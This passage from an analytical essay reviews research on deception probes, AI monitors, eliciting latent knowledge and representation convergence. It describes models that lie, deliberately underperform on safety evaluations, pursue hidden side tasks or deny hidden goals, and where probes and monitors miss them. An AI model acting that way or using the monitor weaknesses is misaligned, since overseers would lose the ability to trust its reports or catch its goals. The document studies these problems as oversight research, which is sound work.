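Most of these detectors are probes, like those that guard Claude. A probe computes a weighted sum of values inside the model. For deception, researchers commonly train probes on pairs of instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps.

They first tell the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and insert the beginning of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the", as its reply. They then repeat this with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The words of the reply are identical, and they stop before the fact is complete, so the probe can't learn from whether the sentence is true. At each token, the researchers record the list of values a at one layer of the network. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

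score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

is close to 1 after the dishonest instruction and close to 0 after the honest one. To test the probe, they average over the tokens of a new answer and see whether deceptive answers score higher than honest ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5.

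Each training example is labeled according to the instruction the model was given. Nothing in the procedure shows that the model was trying to make anyone believe a falsehood, so it may have been role-playing even in the training examples.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained several kinds of probe on Llama 3.3 70B, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the kind described above did best. The tests were much more elaborate than the training data. In one, the model plays a trading bot that acts on an inside tip and then has to explain the trade to its boss. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe's AUC was above 0.96 on tests such as these, but it sometimes flagged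 honest answers.

An AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, but a working detector needs one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set theirs to flag 1% of ordinary answers. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found the released code computed the cut-off from individual tokens instead of whole answers. With the correct calculation, the share of deceptive answers caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

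Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the factual statements for 2.5%. They also wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten sets of answers.

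| Test set (number of answers) | AUC, standard instructions | AUC, best of the 16 types |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a claim (560) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation (125) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating an earlier lie (204) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance (201) | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure (204) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

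An AUC of 0.374 means the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. For example, it flagged a truthful answer from a model that was playing a Boeing spokesperson and had been told to protect the company. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have been reacting to the model's failure to play its part.

The figures in the last column are biased upward because the researchers picked the best probe for each set after seeing the results. A single probe chosen beforehand for all ten sets averaged 0.721. Still, luck doesn't fully explain which probe did best. The best probe on one half of a set was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

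They conclude that probes detect the intent to deceive, and that developers should build separate probes for the kinds of deception that worry them. The strong effect of the instructions is weaker evidence that probes detect intent than it seems, because a probe that detected only which instruction the model had received would also depend heavily on the instructions and hardly at all on the facts. Success on sets with quite different prompts is better evidence, but the results on those sets are mixed.

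Probes trained on some of a set's answers and tested on the rest did far better, with an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Those figures alone could mislead a developer into thinking the problem is solved, because such a probe can use any difference between the two groups of answers in that set, even one unrelated to deception.

### Arguments about camels

Research on human writing shows that success on a single dataset can be misleading. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) could ask the writers what they believed, an advantage that people who study models lack. In the later version of their study, each participant chose a statement that they strongly believed, such as that camels store fat in their humps, confirmed the choice and gave reasons. They then wrote one persuasive argument for the statement and one for its opposite.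 The study defined the second argument as deceptive because it contradicted the writer's belief, whether or not it was true. The resulting dataset, DEFABEL, contains 1,031 and 968 texts in two German sets and 804 in an English one.

Earlier research had linked lying to features such as fewer first-person pronouns and less detail. In DEFABEL, none of the features tested had a statistically significant correlation with deception. The researchers also trained classifiers on each dataset and tested them on topics left out of the training data. The classifiers did about as well as guessing on DEFABEL, but had F1 scores between 0.7 and 0.8 on DEC_OP, an older set of 2,500 true and false opinions about subjects such as abortion. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and guessing scores about 0.5.

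Velutharambath and colleagues think the classifiers had learned regularities of DEC_OP rather than general signs of lying. The strongest support comes from comparing the older datasets. A standard measure of how "authentic" a text sounds correlated with honesty in two sets of opinions, but with deception in a set of one-line statements and a set of personal plans. A detector that learned this cue from the opinions would be biased toward the wrong label on the plans.

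The study gives developers a reason to distrust a probe's score of 0.993 until the same probe succeeds on examples that somebody else collected in a different way. It doesn't prove that text never reveals deception, because the participants had little at stake and persuasive writing may hide signs that would appear elsewhere. It also doesn't test probes, which read a model's internal values and might find something that the text lacks.

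### Could a detector be useful before anyone agrees on a definition?

People made useful thermometers long before they had a theory of temperature, and an optimist can argue that lie detectors may develop the same way. Cooney and colleagues separate two hopes. The weak hope is that a detector helps auditors find bad behaviour, even if it detects only something that tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that it supports confident claims about beliefs, such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal, and only this hope requires labels that are right about the model's mind.

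The weak hope now has good support. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes on 152,980 transcripts, nearly all of them simple or artificial, in which the conversation itself shows whether the final answer is false. They then tested the probes on agents doing simulated office and computing jobs. Some agents also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task, and a language model labelled which of their steps served it. On one set of jobs, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. With cut-offs that flagged 1% of innocent steps, one probe's catch rate for harmful steps by the largest Qwen model was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than a text monitor's, and the probe cost much less to run. The labels recorded whether a step served the side task, so nobody had to decide whether the agent was deceptive. However,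 the agents were following instructions, so the result doesn't show that the probes would catch an agent that misbehaved on its own.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested something closer to the strong hope. Two models may deny the same hidden goal in the same words, one truthfully and the other not, so a monitor that reads only the denial can't tell them apart. Seven of the eight models they used came from Cooney and colleagues, whose probes had averaged an AUC of at most 0.75 on such models. The new probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of examples, since the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could also recognise in the model's written reasoning. A much simpler method, which asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave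 to "yes" and "no", did equally well, with a median AUC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe.

Without agreed examples, it is hard to tell whether a low score means that the probe is wrong or that the label is. The score of 0.63 came from a model trained to do badly at mathematics in English and to deny it. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the label is wrong, because the model may not believe in that conversation that it has the goal. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation, the AUC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, and they support it with a second method of reading the model's internal values. But if researchers accept the label when the probe agrees with it and reject the label when the probe doesn't, the test can't show that the probe is wrong. With a pedestrian detector, they could settle the disagreement by checking whether a pedestrian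 was there.

Another model promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials of this goal to those customers, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when serving free users. An auditor who questioned it only as a free user would learn little about how it treats businesses.

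The optimistic reply would have stronger support if a detector caught false reports that nobody had asked for. Developers could fix the detector and its cut-off in advance, run it on agents doing real work, and later compare the agents' reports with logs that the agents couldn't alter. Investigators who hadn't seen the detector's scores would rerun the task behind each false report with different evidence and incentives, to separate simple mistakes from the rest. Suppose that 100 false reports remained after the mistakes were removed, and that the detector had flagged 90 of them but few of the mistakes and few honest reports. Its true detection rate for such reports would probably lie between 83% and 94%, and it would be useful whatever definition of deception people later adopted. If it caught instructed lies but missed most of these reports, the optimistic reply would fail for that detector.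 The strong hope would require a harder test, against models that a separate team had trained to evade the detector, which Cooney and colleagues call an important next step.

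## Can a learned concept be tied to the thing it is meant to pick out?

A detector could pass even that test while responding to something that merely accompanies lying. Similarly, a pedestrian detector g that has so far flagged every pedestrian and nothing else may be responding to people or to upright shapes with moving legs. If it is responding to the shapes, it could miss someone crossing the road in a wheelchair. Engineers can tie g fairly firmly to pedestrians because they can put a person in front of the camera and then remove them, but harm and deception are much harder to add and remove at will.

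### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unknown symbols. A person who already speaks another language might eventually succeed by drawing on that language and their knowledge of the world, as people do when they decipher ancient scripts. A person with no first language could never start, and Harnad argues that a program that only manipulates symbols according to their shapes is in the same position. Replacing "pedestrian" with "leg", "torso" and "head" would only give such a program more unknown symbols.

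The usual reply was that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad thinks this skips the hard part, which is explaining how a system picks out horses from what reaches its sensors. In his proposal, the system keeps copies of its sensory input, which are enough to tell two horses apart. To identify something as a horse, it also needs a learned detector for the features that distinguish horses from anything they could be confused with. The word "horse" names what this detector picks out, and definitions can then combine words that already have detectors. He suggests using neural networks to learn the detectors.

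On Harnad's account, a pedestrian detector ends the regress of definitions by connecting the word "pedestrian" to something in the world, so it is wrong to object that a learned evaluator only exchanges words for other words. But the features a detector learns depend on what it had to tell apart in training. If its training images contained no mannequins, it may have learned features that mannequins share with people. Harnad explains how a word can be connected to something, but engineers also need to know that the detector has connected "pedestrian" to the right thing.

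Language-model judges are a less clear case. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's argument was aimed only at symbolic AI (programs that apply explicit rules to symbols), not at neural networks. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad distinguishes direct grounding through the senses from indirect grounding through words. A judge trained only on text has at best an indirect connection to an overdose, through people who saw or suffered one. That can be good enough, since most people know about arsenic poisoning only from reading. But it limits how much a longer definition of "harm" can help, because the judge must already apply the definition's terms well. OpenAI's rubrics improved grading because the judge could already apply the term "a single haiku" well.

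### The diamond in the vault

Correct labels may still leave a concept undetermined. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows this with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One network, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

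Some of those actions would keep the diamond safe, but others would let a thief swap it for a convincing fake, and the video would look just as good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the theft somewhere in its calculations. The developers therefore add a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal values and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases that people can judge with confidence.

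Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video.

| Case | Is the diamond there? | A person watching would say | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
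| Training: a clumsy thief takes it on camera | No | No | No | No |
| Later: a skilled thief leaves a perfect copy | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The third case can't appear in training with a correct label, because the people who write the labels would get it wrong. Worse, predictable mistakes in the other labels make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people label 10,000 cases and get 50 wrong in predictable ways, the simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 9,950. Bengio and colleagues described the same difficulty when they compared a theory about harm with a theory about what someone records as harm.

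One fix that Christiano and colleagues consider uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor must calculate that a thief takes the diamond before it can calculate what the camera shows afterwards. The direct translator can answer once the first calculation is done, but the human simulator seems to need the finished video. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that rely on late stages of the calculation.

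In the counterexample, a thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict what people will believe therefore finishes before the honest one, so the penalty favours it.

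Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one possible case where it fails, because they want methods that will still work for systems far more capable than people. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method can fail, but not how often it would fail.

### Later progress on the vault problem

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that a year's work would bring them much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding why it is difficult. The clearest later result, by Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, explains the difficulty but does not remove it. They define an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the system's own model of the world. They first prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable system with enough information is honest exactly when its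 answers are true, so developers might hope to get honesty by rewarding true answers.

Their other theorems describe cases where the guarantee fails. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every optimal system will copy the evaluator instead of reporting its own beliefs. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that copies the evaluator.

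The second theorem applies to training methods that are not biased towards any one of the systems that perform equally well. Actual training methods are biased, for example towards solutions that are easier to learn, though nobody knows whether these biases favour honesty. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of success but does not give the probability of failure. It also does not rule out methods that examine the system's internals. Friedl and colleagues suggest giving feedback based on a model's internal workings, but they offer no solution.

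*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead varies the quality of oversight during training, makes the model's behaviour depend on that quality, and then asks for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. The model has to extrapolate from a series of increasingly good checks. The same ambiguity remains, because the extrapolation could lead to the truth or to whatever an extremely careful person would believe.

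### When the model of the world changes

The direct translator can work only if something in the predictor corresponds to a diamond. Friedl and colleagues assume this, since in their proofs the developers and the system share one list of variables. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what happens without such a list. Suppose programmers tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, and its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains.

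De Blanc's example is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. De Blanc's program searches for a translation between the four-position and five-position models that lets each predict the other's behaviour as closely as possible.

| Position in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
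| Matching position in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |

The right-hand end in the old model still corresponds to the right-hand end in the new one, so the goal carries over. This case is easy because the agent's sensors can detect the ends of the corridor. If the goal had been to stand in the old position 3, the translation would count the new position 4 as complete success and the new position 3 as about half a success. The agent could not learn from the corridor whether the programmers would agree with that scoring. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models.

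Engineers face a smaller version of this problem whenever they retrain a perception network. If a pedestrian detector takes the network's internal values as input, the same neuron may carry different information after retraining, in which case the detector's weights no longer pick out anything in particular.

John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people's own goals already have this form. Most people want others to be happy, not just to look happy. But "happy", like "tree" or "car", is something people infer within their own model of the world, so an AI system meant to help must find out what in the world corresponds to it, if anything. "Tree" is an easy case because examining one tree tells you about others, so including the pattern helps a model predict. But someone may also sincerely want ghosts to be happy, and the system can't improve anything for them because nothing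 in the world corresponds to "ghosts".

Wentworth also describes an AI system that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give low ranks to worlds where they notice mass graves in the news, so the system may conclude that they prefer massacres to go unreported. It would then have learned their estimate of how good a world is, much as the human simulator learned what people would say about the diamond.

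"Pedestrian" and the words for many injuries are like "tree" in that they refer to things that exist. For some systems, "deception" might turn out to be like "ghost" and refer to nothing. If a coding assistant contains nothing that works like a belief, the claim that it didn't believe its own report has nothing to refer to, and a better detector would not help.

### What people would say

One way to fix what a concept refers to is to define it by human responses. Something then counts as a pedestrian if most people would call it one under stated conditions, such as daylight and time to walk around it.

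In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues use this idea to write requirements for vision systems without defining the objects. A detector must keep its answer under any change to the image that would not affect what people perceive. The researchers choose a type of change, such as added noise, describe it mathematically, and search for the largest amount that people could see without perceiving the image differently. The detector fails if its answer changes within that range. For other changes, such as moving an object, its answer must change to match.

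They tried this by adding random noise to one street photograph. The search put the limit of invisible noise at a variance of 0.067. YOLO v4, then a leading detector, already failed at 0.001, labelling a sign as a traffic light. It also found a car it had missed in the clean image.

However, the search used a formula for image quality based on research into human vision, and no person judged the noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, a variance of 0.067 typically changes a pixel by about a quarter of the full brightness range (the square root of the variance), which people would easily notice. The formula therefore probably set the limit much too high. At 0.001, where YOLO failed, the typical change is only about 3%, so the failure still looks like a real fault. The example shows how easily a surrogate can replace the human response that was meant to be the anchor.

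Like any robustness requirement, this one checks only consistency, so a detector that misses the child in every version of the photograph can pass. Hu and colleagues leave open how to handle changes they can't express as simple transformations, such as different clothes on a pedestrian or shadows covering part of an object.

Human judgments can anchor "pedestrian" well, because people mostly agree and can settle many doubtful cases by looking more closely. They are also the natural anchor for the part of "harm" that depends on values, such as how much risk a panel of pharmacists considers acceptable. But the pharmacists' verdict should depend on what happens to the user, which they rarely learn. Defining harm by what they would say if they knew everything relevant gives the term the right content, but nobody can collect those labels. If the definition instead uses what they say after reading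 the answer, a human simulator would satisfy it perfectly.

This anchor is weakest for "deception" because a successful deception changes the responses that are supposed to reveal it. People can judge better with the logs, but logs don't record intentions.

### Changing the thing itself

A stricter requirement is causal contact, which means that the evaluator's output must change when somebody changes the thing itself and stay the same when they change only its appearance or surroundings. Rhodes's intervention tests applied a similar idea to written records. Engineers can test g this way directly, using a parked car and a volunteer.

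| Change to the scene | Should g's answer change? | If g gets it wrong, it may be responding to |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteer leaves the lane | Yes | The street or the crossing |
| The volunteer puts on a long coat | No | Legs |
| The volunteer sits in a wheelchair | No | Standing height |
| A life-size photograph replaces the volunteer | Yes | A flat outline |

Each row distinguishes between two explanations that fit the earlier results equally well. Ordinary test images rarely do this, because people, legs and crossings tend to appear together.

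In the vault, the corresponding test is to secretly replace the diamond with a copy. This changes the direct translator's answer but not the human simulator's. Christiano and colleagues consider a version in which a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result. This person knows which trick they used, so their labels can be right where an observer's would be wrong.

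Their counterexample is a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer. It checks for every way of hacking the camera that people could think of, so it passes every test they could set, but it would still miss a trick based on physics that no person understands. Causal tests cover only changes that people can both make and verify. This limit matters little for a car that brakes for pedestrians, who don't devise tricks beyond human understanding, but it matters a great deal for a system that is more capable than its testers and chooses its own actions.

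Causal contact alone also can't determine which concept an evaluator has. Suppose g responds to people and to statues. It could be a pedestrian detector that misclassifies statues, or an accurate detector of people and statues. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises it against claims that neural networks represent a single underlying reality. Responding to statues is a mistake because the people who wrote the requirement meant to exclude them. Engineers therefore need human responses to decide which changes should matter before causal tests can show whether g responds to those changes.

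This anchor works best for "pedestrian". For "harm", developers can easily change a description. For example, they can add that the user has kidney disease and check whether the judge now objects to a normal dose. This tests how the judge responds to words about harm. To test whether its scores track actual harm, they could randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot, measure what happens to each group, and see whether the scores predict the difference. This would be practical only for harms that are fairly common, measurable and mild enough to allow the experiment.

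Causal tests may be the best available way to tie a learned concept of "deception" to actual deception, because they don't depend on what a deceived observer would say. One such test is to rerun the coding assistant with a different test log or different incentives. A detector's score should change along with the assistant's report. Researchers still can't change a belief directly and confirm that nothing else changed with it.

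### Concepts that any learner would find

The third anchor is the world. Some categories may be so useful for prediction that any capable learner will discover them. Researchers call these natural abstractions. If "pedestrian" is one, a network's concept of a pedestrian would match people's without anyone having to specify it.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one learner's concept must be available to another. Alice and Bob both model two observations, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each uses a hidden variable to explain how the observations are related. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

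- Mediation: once she knows the variable, X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: she could work out the variable from X₁ alone, or from X₂ alone.

For example, X₁ and X₂ might describe two distant parts of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Either part is enough to determine the temperature. Once the temperature is known, knowing the positions of the molecules in one part does not help predict those in the other.

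Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's if hers meets both conditions and his mediates. Any information that X₁ and X₂ share has to go through Bob's variable, and Alice's variable consists of information that they share. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker conditions would guarantee this. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so Alice's must be computable from each of them separately. The results hold approximately when the conditions do.

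Let X₁ and X₂ be pictures of a street from two sides. If both clearly show whether a pedestrian is there, that information is redundant, and by the theorem Bob's variable must contain it. If a van hides the pedestrian from one camera, the information is no longer redundant, so the theorem gives no guarantee in the case where it matters most for a braking car.

Even when the guarantee holds, it can be of almost no practical use. If Bob's variable is the first picture, the function that extracts Alice's answer from it is a pedestrian detector, which is what the engineers were trying to build. The theorem shows that a translation exists, but not that anyone can find or check it. Natural latents also don't always exist.

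### Do models converge?

Whether actual networks arrive at similar concepts is an empirical question. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models' internal representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even between vision and language models. Their main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each one, they listed the ten images that a vision model represented as most similar to the image and the ten captions that a language model represented as most similar to the caption, then counted how many of the listed images had their captions on the other list. The overlap was larger for better language models.

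Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with much larger collections. With 1,024 items, the two lists shared 13.5% of their entries, where chance would give about 1%. With 15 million items, they shared only 0.8%, or about one shared entry for every 12 pairs of lists. The overlap between two models of the same kind did not fall this way. In a small collection, the closest match to a car may be any other car, so the models agree. In a large one, a vision model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

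Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with a model's size even when the representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs so that images and captions no longer matched, and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares all the items at once, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure based on shared neighbours. They infer that models' representations are becoming more alike in which items are close to each other, but not in the distances between items.

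Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies reach different conclusions largely because they measure different things. As a collection grows, the ten nearest neighbours of an item get closer to it, so the same test requires finer agreement. That explains at least part of the drop Koepke and colleagues found. The correction for size can also remove too much when researchers report only the best match among all layers of two networks. In one family of language models, it turned a trend of +0.68 into −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the change from each model separately, without comparing representations. At fixed layers the trend kept its direction, so they consider it an open question whether representations converge as a whole.

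*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models do share some large-scale structure, which it measures with a tree that connects all the items by short links. According to Shi and colleagues, about 88% of the links that image and text models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the earlier evidence.

These findings suggest that capable models will usually share a rough category such as "person in a street". They give no reason to expect that models will agree about the man sitting on his bicycle with one foot on the ground, because how to classify him depends on details and on the purpose of the rule.

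### Converging on a mistake

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but reports no consensus on what the models are converging to. They may be finding real patterns in the world, or they may be learning the same errors from the same photographs, captions and websites. Shared errors would fit the measurements showing that accurate models tend to give the same wrong answers. The neighbour test can't distinguish these possibilities, because it compares models only with each other. *The Concept of Representation in ML* similarly warns that, without a further account of what fixes a representation's content, convergence may reflect spurious correlation.

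Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing cases where common training data are misleading but people can check the facts. A person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, as Elaine Herzberg was, is one such case if most training images of a person with a bicycle show somebody riding. If detectors trained on separate data all classify the person as a pedestrian, their agreement probably reflects something real, but if they all classify the person as a cyclist, they share a mistake that their agreement would make harder to notice.

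Natural abstractions could tie the term "pedestrian" to actual pedestrians in clear cases, if causal tests support the link. They could do the same for parts of "harm", such as poisoning or a broken bone, which any good model of the human body would probably represent. They can't determine how much risk is worth taking for pain relief, because two models could predict every outcome equally well and still set different limits on acceptable risk.

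For "deception", redundancy fails when a lie succeeds, because nobody can work out the speaker's belief from what the speaker said. The belief is therefore not a natural latent of the statement and the speaker's later actions. Models trained on human writing may still converge on the ordinary concept of lying, since novels and court records contain many examples of it. That would help a judge recognise a liar in a story, but it wouldn't show that the coding assistant has the beliefs and intentions that the concept requires.
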